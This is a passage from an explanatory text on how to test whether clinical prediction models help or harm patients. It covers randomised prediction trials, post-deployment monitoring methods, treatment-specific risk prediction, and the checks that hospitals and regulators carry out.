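Before building a prognostic model, researchers could test whether predictions affect outcomes, as Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose in *Actions Have Consequences*. They would randomly assign each person a prediction of "yes" or "no", let people act on it, and compare how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. Random assignment is necessary because a real model would give "yes" and "no" to different kinds of people, whose outcomes could differ even if the predictions had no effect.

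If the outcome occurs at a rate of α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, their formula for the minimum number of people in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

The constant, 3.841, is the value that a chi-squared test, a standard comparison of two rates, must exceed for significance at the usual 5% level. For rates of 40% and 20%, the formula gives 3.841 × 0.84 / 0.08, or 41 people per group. For 22% and 20%, it gives 3.841 × 0.6636 / 0.0008, or about 3,200 per group.

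These numbers are too small for a reliable test. The formula gives the sample size at which the expected result only just reaches the threshold. Even if the effect is real, chance will push the actual result below the threshold about half the time, so the test has a power of about 50%. Medical trials usually aim for at least 80%, which takes about twice as many people.

| Outcome rates | People per group by the formula | People per group for 80% power | Extra outcomes in the worse group at 80% power |
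|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 41 | 82 | 16 |
| 22% and 20% | 3,187 | 6,510 | 130 |

If the outcome is death, the last column is the number of additional people who die because they were assigned the more harmful prediction. More people die in trials that detect smaller effects, because halving the difference between the death rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed but only halves the added risk to each. The number of additional deaths therefore roughly doubles.

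The test may also miss an effect. In the earlier example of a heart drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half, a random prediction of high risk would lead doctors to prescribe the drug, but the overall rate of heart attacks would stay the same. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can show that predictions affect outcomes, but can't rule out an effect if people respond differently.

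The researchers found no existing dataset designed to study this question, so they used records from a Japanese online clothes shop that had placed recommended items on the page at random. A shop can run such an experiment because a badly placed item harms no one. The researchers treated an item's position as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks slightly in the men's section and not detectably in the women's. Even with samples of 100,000, the test detected the effect in the men's section only about half the time.

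A test that uses random forecasts is much harder to justify in a hospital, because doctors would treat patients according to invented forecasts. If they followed the forecasts closely, the experiment would assign treatment at random, and patients in an ordinary radiotherapy trial would expect to be asked for their consent to that. Telling doctors that the forecasts were random would protect patients but defeat the purpose of the test, because doctors would ignore them. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such tests may be unethical in some fields. They suggest that if a small effect can't be ruled out by other means, it may be wrong to deploy a model there.

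A trial that randomly shows or hides a model's real predictions is easier to defend than one that randomises the predictions themselves, because nobody receives a false prediction. It also directly measures whether using the model helps, but the model must already exist. Hospitals that still wanted to randomise predictions could include only patients whose risk is close to the treatment threshold, for whom "high risk" and "low risk" are almost equally justified. They would then learn how predictions affect outcomes in those patients, but not in patients at very high risk, for whom a bleak prediction may matter most.

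## How can harm be detected without a randomised trial?

A hospital that can't run a trial can still look for harm if it tracks treatments and outcomes as well as predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that monitoring should focus on changes in treatment policy and patient outcomes, because a harmful model can keep a good AUC. It is hard to estimate what would have happened to the same patients without the model, and every method depends on an assumption that a trial wouldn't need.

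### What to record

For each prediction, the hospital needs to know when the model made it, what data it used, and who saw the prediction, if anyone. It also needs to know what staff then did and what happened to the patient. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software at Stanford that stores every prediction with the patient's identifier, the time and the input data, and adds the outcome once it is known. These records are enough to calculate an AUC, but to find the harm at the radiotherapy centre, they would also have to show who received radiotherapy.

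Staff don't choose at random which patients to consult a model about, and the records need to reflect that too. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) lists the distortions that could affect a model predicting unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. Doctors may use it only for difficult cases, or earlier in a patient's stay than its developers intended. A hospital may also be more willing to readmit someone from the emergency department because the model had called that person high-risk, so the prediction helps to cause the recorded outcome. This problem affects deaths much less than readmissions or transfers to intensive care, which depend partly on staff decisions.

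The hospital should compare outcomes by subgroup, including subgroups defined by characteristics the model doesn't use. Otherwise it could miss a case like the heart drug that helped some patients and harmed others with the same predicted risk. Some subgroups will look different by chance, so it is better to choose a few in advance, starting with those whose treatment the model is most likely to change.

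### Running the model silently

In a silent period, the model makes predictions for current patients but nobody sees them. Corbin and colleagues did this with 12 models that predict whether a laboratory test will come back abnormal, which could help doctors avoid unnecessary tests. On records from 2015 to 2021, the models had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.88. During a five-week silent period in early 2023, all 12 AUCs were lower, by 0.01 to 0.08, although some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

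Corbin's group suggest several reasons. Patients or their care may have changed since 2021. Some data in the archive may not have reached the live record in time for the model to use them, and some items may not have matched between the two systems. Silent running can also expose a badly chosen test group, such as one that excluded patients based on information unavailable at the time of the prediction. The group recommend basing the final decision on whether to deploy on the silent results, not the earlier ones. Their computing costs were less than $300, though a hospital also needs skilled staff to connect the systems.

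Running a model silently, without letting its predictions affect decisions, can't show whether using it would help or harm anyone. The radiotherapy model would have passed such a test, because the centre was still treating everyone and 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived, as the model predicted.

But a silent period also gives the hospital a baseline record of how doctors treat the patients whom the model would flag, and how those patients fare, before the predictions can influence care. At the radiotherapy centre, comparing later records with this baseline would have revealed the loss of treatment for fast-growing tumours and the fall in survival that followed.

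### Comparing one period with another

The simplest evaluation compares outcomes before and after deployment. This works only if nothing else affecting those outcomes changed, which is rarely a safe assumption. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other policies may change at the same time and that outcomes may already have been improving or worsening. A hospital may also have bought the model after an unusually bad year, in which case the next year would probably have been better without it.

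An interrupted time series deals with existing trends. Researchers fit a line to the outcomes before deployment, extend it, and see whether later outcomes depart from it:

rate in month t = a + b × t + c × D + d × (months since deployment)

D is 0 before deployment and 1 afterwards, and the last term is 0 before deployment. The old trend is b, any sudden jump is c, and any change in the trend is d.

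Comparing outcomes with their earlier trend can reveal harm that a simple before-and-after comparison misses. Suppose a ward's death rate was 13%, 12%, 11% and 10% in the four years before it adopted a model, and 10% in each of the next two years. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 9% and then 8%, so the model may have done harm. In a before-and-after comparison, the model would seem to have helped, because the average rate fell from 11.5% to 10%.

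The method assumes that the trend would have continued, but a death rate can't keep falling by a point a year indefinitely. The method also fails if something else changes at deployment. For example, a hospital may change how it records complications when it installs the new software.

Separating the jump from the trend also shows whether an effect lasts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related research, describes a study by Cho and colleagues of a model used to prevent falls. Nurses took more measures aimed at patients' particular risks, and the rate of falls dropped at once. However, the trend showed no lasting improvement, and injuries from falls did not decrease.

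### Comparing with a place that lacks the model

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison site that doesn't use the model. Researchers subtract the change in outcomes at that site from the change at the site with the model. In the earlier example, a new cancer drug hid the effect of withholding radiotherapy. A comparison with a centre that adopted the drug but kept giving radiotherapy could have exposed the harm.

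| Survival with fast-growing tumours | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre that adopted the model | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Centre without the model | 40% | 55% | +15 points |

The difference is 0 − 15 = −15 points. For every 100 of these patients, 15 die within six months who would have lived if the first centre had continued radiotherapy alongside the new drug.

The key assumption is that survival at the two centres would have changed by the same amount without the model. Researchers can check whether survival changed in parallel in earlier years. If it did, the assumption is more believable, but not proven. The method gives the wrong answer if only one centre gets the new drug, or if the model affects the comparison centre, for instance because some doctors work at both.

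CHARTwatch, a warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, shows how much the choice of comparison can affect the result. The system alerts staff to patients at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), an announcement by the hospital's network, Unity Health Toronto, reports 26% fewer unanticipated deaths on the general medicine ward after the system's introduction than before. According to the nursing review, the same research also included a difference-in-differences analysis, whose estimate was imprecise and compatible with no effect.

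The second result doesn't show that CHARTwatch failed, because a controlled estimate is usually less precise. It combines four uncertain rates instead of two. If all four groups are the same size and have similar rates, its confidence interval is about 1.4 (√2) times as wide, and a small comparison ward makes it wider still. The 26% may be roughly right, but the controlled analysis doesn't rule out that deaths would have fallen by as much without the system.

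### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

Many models trigger an alert only above a certain score. Researchers can then compare patients just above and just below that threshold using regression discontinuity, the method used in the Wisconsin schools study. They plot outcomes against scores, fit a line on each side of the threshold and measure the gap between the lines at that point.

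In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) applied the method to an Epic model that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100. On four wards at Stanford, a score of 65 triggered an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, with instructions to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action.

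Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. The main outcome was a call to the emergency response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. At the threshold, the alert reduced the risk of this outcome by 10.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1).

Gallo's group checked the result in several ways. Patients did not bunch on one side of the threshold, as they might have if staff had manipulated the scores. Age and other illnesses did not change abruptly at the threshold either. The researchers also repeated the analysis with scores that the software had calculated without issuing alerts, and found no clear gap. A less reassuring check varied the range of scores included. The estimate always favoured the alert, but when the range extended more than 9 points from the threshold, the uncertainty interval included the possibility of no effect.

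The study can't rule out harm. The estimated effect on deaths in hospital was close to zero, but the interval ran from 6.4 fewer deaths per hundred patients to 5.6 more. A fall in transfers to intensive care is also ambiguous. Staff may have stopped patients from deteriorating, or they may have kept some on the ward who should have moved.

Regression discontinuity would suit the radiotherapy centre if its model gave a full range of predictions instead of two. Patients with a predicted survival of 51% would get radiotherapy and those with 49% would not. If 51% of the first group survived but only 33% of the second, nearly all of the 18-point gap would be the effect of withholding radiotherapy. The centre could estimate this effect from its own records, without a baseline or a comparison site. But it would learn little about patients with a predicted survival of 20%. The method also fails if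 something else changes at the same score, such as eligibility for another treatment.

### Correcting accuracy for treatment

The methods so far measure what happened to patients. A hospital may also want to know whether the model's predictions are still right, which is hard to tell when doctors treat the people it flags. One solution is to check the predictions against the outcomes of untreated patients, after correcting for how they differ from treated patients.

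Suppose a model flags 100 patients and predicts that 45% of them will return to hospital within 30 days without an early follow-up appointment. Half of the patients are severely ill. Doctors arrange appointments for 40 of the severely ill patients and 10 of the less severely ill, and 31 of the 100 patients return to hospital. The table shows the patients who had no appointment.

| | Severe | Less severe | All |
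|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Patients without an appointment | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Readmissions among them | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Chance of having no appointment | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Readmissions after weighting | 6 / 0.2 = 30 | 12 / 0.8 = 15 | 45 |

The overall readmission rate is 31%, so the model's prediction seems too high. The rate among patients without an appointment is 18 in 50, or 36%, which is also below the prediction. But most of these patients were less severe cases. Weighting corrects for this by dividing each group's readmissions by that group's chance of having no appointment. Each severe case without an appointment then counts as five severe cases, and each less severe one counts as 1.25. The corrected rate is 45%, as the model predicted.

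The appointments also reduced readmissions. The 50 patients who had one were readmitted 31 − 18 = 13 times. They would have been readmitted 27 times (24 for severe patients and 3 for the others) at the rates seen without appointments, which were 60% for severe patients and 30% for the others.

Even so, deploying the model may have done harm. Suppose 12 of the 13 readmissions were among the 40 severe patients and 1 was among the 10 less severe ones, and that an appointment lowers the risk from 60% to 30% for severe patients and from 30% to 10% for less severe ones. If the hospital used to arrange appointments for everyone, 15 + 5 = 20 of the 100 patients would have returned. Now 31 do, so the new policy causes 11 more readmissions even though the predictions are correct and the treatment works. The hospital could discover this only if it knew how it had treated such patients before.

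### When the correction fails

Weighting assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the patient's risk. Feng and colleagues stress that nobody can verify this assumption from the data. Suppose the doctors could see which severe patients were frail and made sure those patients had appointments, but nobody recorded the frailty. Without appointments, 80% of all the severe patients might have returned, although only 60% of the ten sturdier ones did. The true rate for the 100 patients would then be 55%, but the corrected rate would still be 45%, so the model would appear to be right when its predictions were too low.

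The method also needs enough untreated patients of every kind. If only one severe patient had no appointment, that patient would represent all 50, and the corrected rate would be 65% or 15% depending on whether that one person returned. If every severe patient had an appointment, the records could not show how often such patients return without one. Feng's group point out that this problem is more likely when the model is more accurate. A hospital can leave out subgroups in which almost everyone is treated, but it then stops checking the predictions for the patients whose treatment depends on them most.

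Even with ten untreated severe patients, the estimate's 95% interval runs from about 28% to 62%, which is too wide to distinguish a correct prediction from a serious overestimate. With ten times as many patients, the margin would be about 5 percentage points either way.

### Monitoring over time

Jenkins and colleagues suggest checking each prediction as soon as its outcome is known, which statisticians call prequential testing. A common tool is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions and sets off an alarm when the sum passes a limit. If a model predicts a 20% risk and the true risk rises to 30%, each patient adds 0.1 on average, and the sum reaches about 10 after 100 patients. Chance alone would seldom push the sum past 8 in that many patients, but the limit has to be higher in practice because the chart repeats the test after every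 patient.

A chart that ignores treatment can raise a false alarm when doctors successfully treat high-risk patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, therefore monitor only untreated patients and compare them with others who had the same predicted risk. Their method doesn't need weights, and they show that it is valid under either of two conditions.

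The first is that among patients who share the same prediction and any other recorded characteristics the chart takes into account, treatment doesn't depend on the risk they would face untreated. The second allows doctors to use unrecorded information, as long as its effect stays the same. If untreated patients at a given predicted risk have always been 10 points safer than all patients at that risk, the 10 points cancel out of any change the chart shows.

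The second condition can fail just when it is needed. A doctor who suspects that the model has become unreliable may rely more on her own judgement, which changes how the untreated patients are selected. In a simulation where this happened just as the model deteriorated, the chance of detecting the problem dropped by 30%.

Too much trust in the model can also delay an alarm. In another of the 2022 simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When risks changed mainly among high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to detect the change than when doctors ignored the model, because few of those patients were left untreated. When the change affected low-risk patients just as much, trust in the model made little difference to the detection time.

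The researchers also tried the chart on real records, with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the chart raised an alarm for a version of the model that was never updated, while a version that they kept retraining remained well calibrated. But as the radiotherapy example showed, good calibration after retraining doesn't mean that patients are getting the right treatment.

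Correcting for treatment matters because it is hard to predict how quickly an uncorrected chart will detect a change. In Feng and colleagues' simulations of the readmission model, the uncorrected chart was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients but among the slowest in some other situations. The most sensitive corrected method checked for predictions that were too extreme in any subgroup. Its alarms are harder to interpret because they may come from a small group for which the model was never well calibrated.

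### An order of checks

The quickest checks don't require outcomes, so a hospital can begin with them:

1. Run the model silently. Correct any data faults, and record how doctors treat each subgroup and how its patients fare.
2. After deployment, compare each subgroup's treatment with the silent period. If no treatment or other care has changed, the model can hardly have helped or harmed anyone.
3. Where treatment has changed, compare outcomes with the baseline, with the earlier trend and, if possible, with a site that lacks the model.
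4. If staff act on a threshold, compare patients just above and just below it.
5. Then check accuracy, corrected for treatment, before deciding whether to retrain.

The last step should be to separate what Fybish and Susnjak call external shifts, such as an ageing population, from shifts that the model caused. Naive updating is the wrong remedy for the second kind.

A hospital should pause a model when a subgroup gets less of a treatment and its outcomes worsen, regardless of the model's AUC. It should also pause the model if a subgroup gets more of a treatment and its outcomes worsen, since the treatment may be harming those patients. Either pattern can have another cause, such as sicker patients arriving, so the hospital should investigate before deciding whether to withdraw the model. During the pause, doctors return to the earlier treatment rule while the model keeps making predictions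 that they don't see. If outcomes then recover, there is stronger evidence that using the model caused the harm.

Less treatment with unchanged outcomes is no reason to pause, because it may be what the hospital wanted. But if almost everyone or almost no one in a subgroup now gets the treatment, the records will soon be of little use for judging its effect, and the hospital should consider a holdout group or a trial.

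Changes in treatment also show up much sooner than changes in outcomes. At the radiotherapy centre, 5 of the first 25 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months under the new policy, compared with the 10 expected from the baseline. If survival were still 40%, a result that bad would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But if the centre sees 100 such patients a year, it needs three months to see the first 25 and another six to learn whether the last of them survived. By then it would have withheld radiotherapy from about 75 patients, 15 of whom would have lived at least six months with it but not without it. The drop in treatment would be obvious within the first few patients, early enough for someone to ask for evidence that radiotherapy didn't help them.

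## Can a model predict the outcome of each treatment instead?

A model can estimate a patient's risk under each treatment option. Statisticians call this prediction under interventions. To build such a model, researchers need data from randomised trials or records that show why doctors treated some patients and not others. These models exist for liver transplants, statins and antidepressants, but there is little evidence yet on whether using them helps patients.

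### Two risks for each patient

An ordinary model estimates E(Y | X), the average outcome Y among people with characteristics X under the care they happened to get. Prediction under interventions estimates two quantities:

E(Y¹ | X) and E(Y⁰ | X)

Y¹ is the outcome a person would have with the treatment, and Y⁰ is the outcome they would have without it. In the earlier statin example, the risk was 8% with the statin and 12% without it, while the ordinary model predicted 10%.

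Trials usually report the average treatment effect, E(Y¹ − Y⁰), which is a single number for all patients. Suppose a drug for heart failure lowers the risk of death from 50% to 30% in severe cases and from 20% to 10% in mild ones. If 40% of patients have severe disease, the average effect is a reduction of 14 percentage points, although no patient's risk falls by 14 points.

Even when the difference in risk between treatment options is right for a patient's own group, it doesn't show how high each risk is. A treatment that lowers the risk of dying from 20% to 10% halves it, but one that lowers it from 95% to 85% leaves the patient very likely to die, and some people would refuse such a treatment if it were unpleasant. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore consider the two separate risks more informative than the difference between them.

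Developers also have to say exactly what "without treatment" means. *Prediction under interventions* (Van Geloven, 2024) gives the example of a patient's five-year cardiovascular risk "if she decides not to use" blood pressure tablets. Under that wording, she could still start them next month. Her risk if she takes none for the whole five years is more clearly defined but harder to estimate.

### Using trial data

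A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so researchers can fit an ordinary prediction model to each arm and estimate a patient's risk with and without the treatment. But this needs a large trial. Detecting a fall in risk from 12% to 8% with 80% power takes about 880 patients per arm for just one kind of patient. A model can use data from similar patients to reduce that number, but only by assuming that the treatment works similarly in them. Trials also tend to exclude older and sicker people. And if many participants stop taking a drug, the trial no longer directly measures the risk for someone who keeps taking it.

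Developers can instead estimate the untreated risk from a large set of records and apply the relative effect of treatment from published trials. Van Geloven cites Predict, a British tool for breast cancer, as an example. If a patient's untreated risk is 12% and a drug cuts risk by a third, the predicted risk with the drug is 8%. This method avoids confounding in the estimated effect, but it assumes that the effect found in the trial applies to patients outside it and that treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion.

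A trial's odds ratio can understate how much a treatment helps individual patients. Suppose a drug multiplies every patient's odds of death by 0.25, and half of a trial's patients have a 20% risk of death and half an 80% risk. Their risks fall to 6% and 50%, so the overall death rate falls from 50% to 28%. The trial's odds ratio would be 0.39 rather than 0.25, and a developer who applied it to individual patients would underestimate the benefit.

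### Using ordinary records

Hospital records cover far more people than trials do, but doctors chose who got the treatment. The table shows invented records for the heart failure drug. All 1,000 patients have the same age, blood pressure and other characteristics the finished model will use. They differ only in how severe their disease is, which a specialist scan showed.

| | Severe | Mild | All |
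|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Treated | 360 | 100 | 460 |
| Deaths among treated | 108 (30%) | 10 (10%) | 118 (26%) |
| Untreated | 40 | 500 | 540 |
| Deaths among untreated | 20 (50%) | 100 (20%) | 120 (22%) |

The last column makes the drug look harmful, because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. Standardisation corrects this by applying each group's death rate to the full mix of patients, 40% severe and 60% mild:

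risk if treated = (0.4 × 30%) + (0.6 × 10%) = 18%

risk if untreated = (0.4 × 50%) + (0.6 × 20%) = 32%

Inverse probability weighting, the method described earlier for monitoring, gives the same answer. Of the severe patients, 90% received the drug, so the 108 deaths among those treated count as 108/0.9 = 120. One in six mild patients received it, so the 10 deaths among them count as 60. The total is 180 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 18%, if everyone were treated. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 20/0.1 + 100/(5/6) = 320 deaths, or 32%, if no one were treated.

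A family doctor without access to the scan can use the 18% and 32% estimates. A specialist who has the scan should use a model that includes severity, which would give 30% and 50%, or 10% and 20%, depending on how severe the patient's condition is. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) stresses that developers need severity data to correct for doctors' choices, but the finished model doesn't have to use severity as an input.

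Real records contain too many combinations of characteristics for a table like this, so researchers use statistical models to fill it in. They model the outcome for standardisation and the doctors' choices for weighting. Either method can give wrong results if its model is wrong.

### The assumptions

Both methods rest on three assumptions, whichever statistical models researchers use.

As with the weighting used for monitoring, the records must contain every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome (no unmeasured confounding). If nobody had recorded severity in the example, the best available estimates of the risk of death would have been 26% with the drug and 22% without it. A doctor who trusted these estimates would withhold a drug that prevents 14 deaths per 100 patients.

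The data must also include both treated and untreated patients of every kind, a condition statisticians call positivity. If all 400 severe patients had received the drug, software would often still produce an estimate of their risk without it. If the software applied the halving of risk seen in mild patients to severe ones, it would estimate their untreated risk at 60%, when the true risk is 50%.

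Finally, the treatment has to mean the same thing throughout (consistency). If "physiotherapy" in a hospital's records covers both a single session and three months of daily exercise, a predicted risk "with physiotherapy" describes an unknown mixture of the two.

Predicting the outcome of each treatment is harder when treatment continues for years. A patient may start tablets because her blood pressure has risen since the prediction, so researchers need her later readings as well as the first one. They can't simply add the later readings to the model as predictors, because those readings don't exist yet when the doctor needs the prediction, and earlier treatment may have altered them.

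### Checking risks that nobody can fully observe

Each patient is either treated or untreated, so nobody can directly compare both predictions with what happened to that patient. Checking the predicted untreated risk against only the people who went untreated can be misleading. In the heart failure example, 22% of them died, so a prediction of 22% would look more accurate than the correct prediction of 32%.

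Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, correct the comparison. To check predictions for "no transplant", they follow each patient on the waiting list until the day of a transplant and then stop counting. Patients who remain get extra weight, so that they also stand in for similar patients who have left. The weight is

1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)

where each p is the probability that a patient with that medical history continues without a transplant at that visit. If the probabilities at two visits are 0.8 and 0.5, a patient who remains after both counts as 2.5 patients. Researchers then calculate calibration, AUC and other measures on the weighted data. They have to estimate the weights afresh in the validation data, because doctors there may choose patients differently.

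The choice of check can determine which model scores better. Boyer and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, about half of whom received a treatment, and fitted two models to predict the outcome without treatment. One model ignored treatment and the other used weighting. The table shows their average squared errors over 10,000 repetitions.

| Model | Usual check | Weighted check | True error if nobody is treated |
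|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Uses weighting | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The model that is worse for the treatment decision has about half the error of the better one on the usual check, so a developer who chose by ordinary accuracy would pick the wrong model. A review cited by Keogh and van Geloven found 13 studies of prediction under interventions, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed.

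The weighted check relies on the same assumptions as the models it tests, so a hidden confounder can bias both. If severity were not recorded, the false risks of 26% and 22% would appear perfectly calibrated. Keogh and van Geloven deliberately broke the assumptions in some of their simulations. Although the weighted estimates became biased, they were less biased than the shortcut's in 58 of 64 comparisons. That is a good reason to prefer weighting to the shortcut, but the researchers could measure the bias only because they had generated the data and so knew the true answer.

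A trial of the treatment is a stronger check on the model's predictions, because it assigns patients to treatment at random. Even then, errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a group, as the effects of the earlier heart drug did.

### Statins and liver transplants

Boyer's group applied their methods to the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke in people who take no statins. They used data from 4,149 participants in an American study, 288 of whom had such an event. A model that ignored statins started during follow-up generally underestimated the statin-free risk. A weighted model was better calibrated.

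The evidence on ranking is weaker. The two models had almost the same AUC by the usual check, 0.710 for the ordinary one and 0.708 for the weighted one. When the researchers estimated how well each would rank people if nobody took statins, the AUCs were 0.740 for the ordinary model and 0.751 for the weighted one, a small difference given standard errors of 0.023. Their method combines a model of the outcome with a model of who gets treated, and works if either is right. Using only one of these at a time gave the weighted model an AUC of 0.727 or 0.778. The estimates should roughly agree if the outcome and treatment models are both right, so Boyer and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that at least one was wrong.

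Keogh and van Geloven's own application concerns a decision with much higher stakes. They used records of 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. Their models estimate the risk that a person will die, or become too ill to stay on the list, within three years.

| | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
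| Observed rate divided by predicted rate | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| AUC at three years | 0.78 | 0.55 |

On average, both predictions are close to the corrected rates. The model is fairly good at ranking patients by their risk without a transplant, but barely better than chance at ranking them by their risk with one. Its predictions of risk with a transplant also vary little, so ranking candidates by predicted benefit would give nearly the same order as ranking them by risk without a transplant. In this application, predicting the risk with a transplant is mainly useful for estimating how large the benefit is.

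### Does using such models help patients?

Since 2018, Britain has used predicted benefit to decide which patients are offered donated livers. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines this benefit as a patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. The score that estimates it uses seven donor and 21 recipient characteristics, according to *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter that calls for more transparency.

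*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplantation did not get worse. Survival from the day of joining the list improved. These results come from comparing the periods before and after the scheme began. Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose patients by need. The scheme introduced national offering and the benefit score together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the predictions.

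Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score appears to discriminate by age, and that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they are. One possible reason is that the score counts survival over only five years. Suppose a young patient would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, and an older patient 1 year without and 10 with. The transplant would give the young patient 27 more years and the older one 9. But within the first five years, the young patient gains only 2 years and the older one 4, so the older patient comes first. Every prediction in this example is correct, and the ranking results from the choice of outcome, as it did with the algorithm that predicted health costs.

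PETRUSHKA is a tool for choosing an antidepressant. *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility* reports that its developers used data from 130 trials with over 40,000 participants and the records of more than 25 million English primary care patients. Patients also rank the side effects they most want to avoid. A randomised trial assigned 540 people with depression in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or to usual care. After eight weeks, 17% of the tool's group had stopped taking their prescribed drug, compared with 27% of the usual care group. At 24 weeks, the tool's group had an average depression score of 7.1 on a scale from 0 to 27, compared with 9.2 for usual care.

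The University of Oxford (2026), which developed the tool, calls this the first demonstration that a clinical prediction tool is effective in mental health. The result on stopping treatment is fairly convincing, but the result on symptoms is less so because fewer than half of each group supplied a score at 24 weeks and patients knew whether they had used the tool. The trial also doesn't show what the predictions contributed, since people may keep taking a drug because someone asked which side effects worried them. To isolate the effect of the predictions, researchers would have to ask both groups about side effects and give predictions to only one.

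### Is an ordinary risk sometimes safer?

Predicting a risk for each treatment depends on an untestable assumption, so it can be reasonable to prefer an ordinary prediction, clearly labelled as the risk under current care. In the heart failure example, an ordinary model would predict a 24% risk of death without estimating the drug's effect. A model that predicted the risks with and without the drug, but lacked data on severity, would make the drug wrongly appear harmful. When the records omit doctors' main reasons for treating people, the ordinary prediction is better, and developers shouldn't offer a risk for each treatment.

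But doctors may use the ordinary risk to choose treatments anyway. Van Geloven cites a review of COVID-19 prediction models in which 64% of the papers recommended their model for treatment decisions. A careful label protects patients only if its readers look elsewhere for evidence about the treatment.

Developers can also estimate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reverse the advice. If the predicted risks under the two treatments are 32% and 18%, the confounder would have to account for the 14-point gap. If they are 12% and 11%, a weak confounder could be enough, and a doctor should treat the difference as unknown.

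Developers can estimate just the risk without treatment when a low risk is enough to rule treatment out. This is easier because they need data on enough untreated patients of every kind, but none on treated patients. They still have to correct for how doctors chose whom to leave untreated.

### Models that simulate a patient's future

Some newer models generate a sequence of later events from a patient's medical history. They seem well suited to what-if questions, since a user could enter a different treatment and run the simulation again.

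In *Saga*, Li, Tian and Su (2026) describe a model of this type for cancer, built from the records of 461,370 patients at 112 centres. It predicts the next event and when it will happen, adds both to the patient's history, and repeats. It can also generate the scans that might accompany those events. Its AUC for predicting whether a cancer would progress within a year was 0.88 in the internal test and 0.86 at hospitals whose data were not used to train it.

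Users can change the treatment entered into Saga and see how the predicted risk changes. Li and colleagues state that such changes "do not estimate causal treatment effects". The model learned what happened to patients who received each treatment, and those groups also differed in other ways. A simulator trained on the heart failure records without the scans would produce about 257 deaths in a thousand simulated futures with the drug, and about 222 in a thousand without it. Running more simulations would give a more precise estimate of the same false difference.

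Detailed histories give such models an advantage. A model trained on data that included the scans could learn the correct risks for severe and mild disease, because the data would contain the reason for the doctors' choice. But the data would need to contain all the important reasons, and developers can't confirm this by measuring how well the model predicts.

Long simulations raise a further problem if the model also generates later treatments. A simulated patient who gets no drug today may start it next month, as similar patients did in the records. The simulation then estimates the patient's risk when current care resumes after a delay, but the doctor wanted the risk without the drug.

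Li and colleagues compared Saga's predictions with what later happened to real patients, and asked two experienced physicians whether its simulated histories were plausible. Both are sensible tests of a forecast under the care those patients received. To test whether a simulator can predict the outcome of each treatment, researchers could give it the histories of people entering a randomised trial, simulate everyone under both treatments, and check whether the difference in outcomes matches the trial's result.

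## What do hospitals, reporting guidelines and regulators check?

Most American hospitals that use prediction models say they check the models for accuracy and monitor at least some of them after deployment. The national surveys don't show how many hospitals check whether patients do better or worse. Reporting guidelines and regulators also focus on how well a model predicts, so a model that stays accurate could meet most of their requirements even if patients do worse.

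### What hospitals say they do

The best figures come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals had prediction models built into their records software in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The table shows how many of those hospitals had checked the models on their own data.

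| Type of check | All or most models | At least a few models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias, such as more false alarms for one racial group | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after deployment | 58% | 79% | 18% |

For any given check, only about 3% to 5% of hospitals said they didn't do it. More worrying, nearly one in five respondents didn't know whether anyone monitored the models after deployment, even though the respondent was usually the chief information officer.

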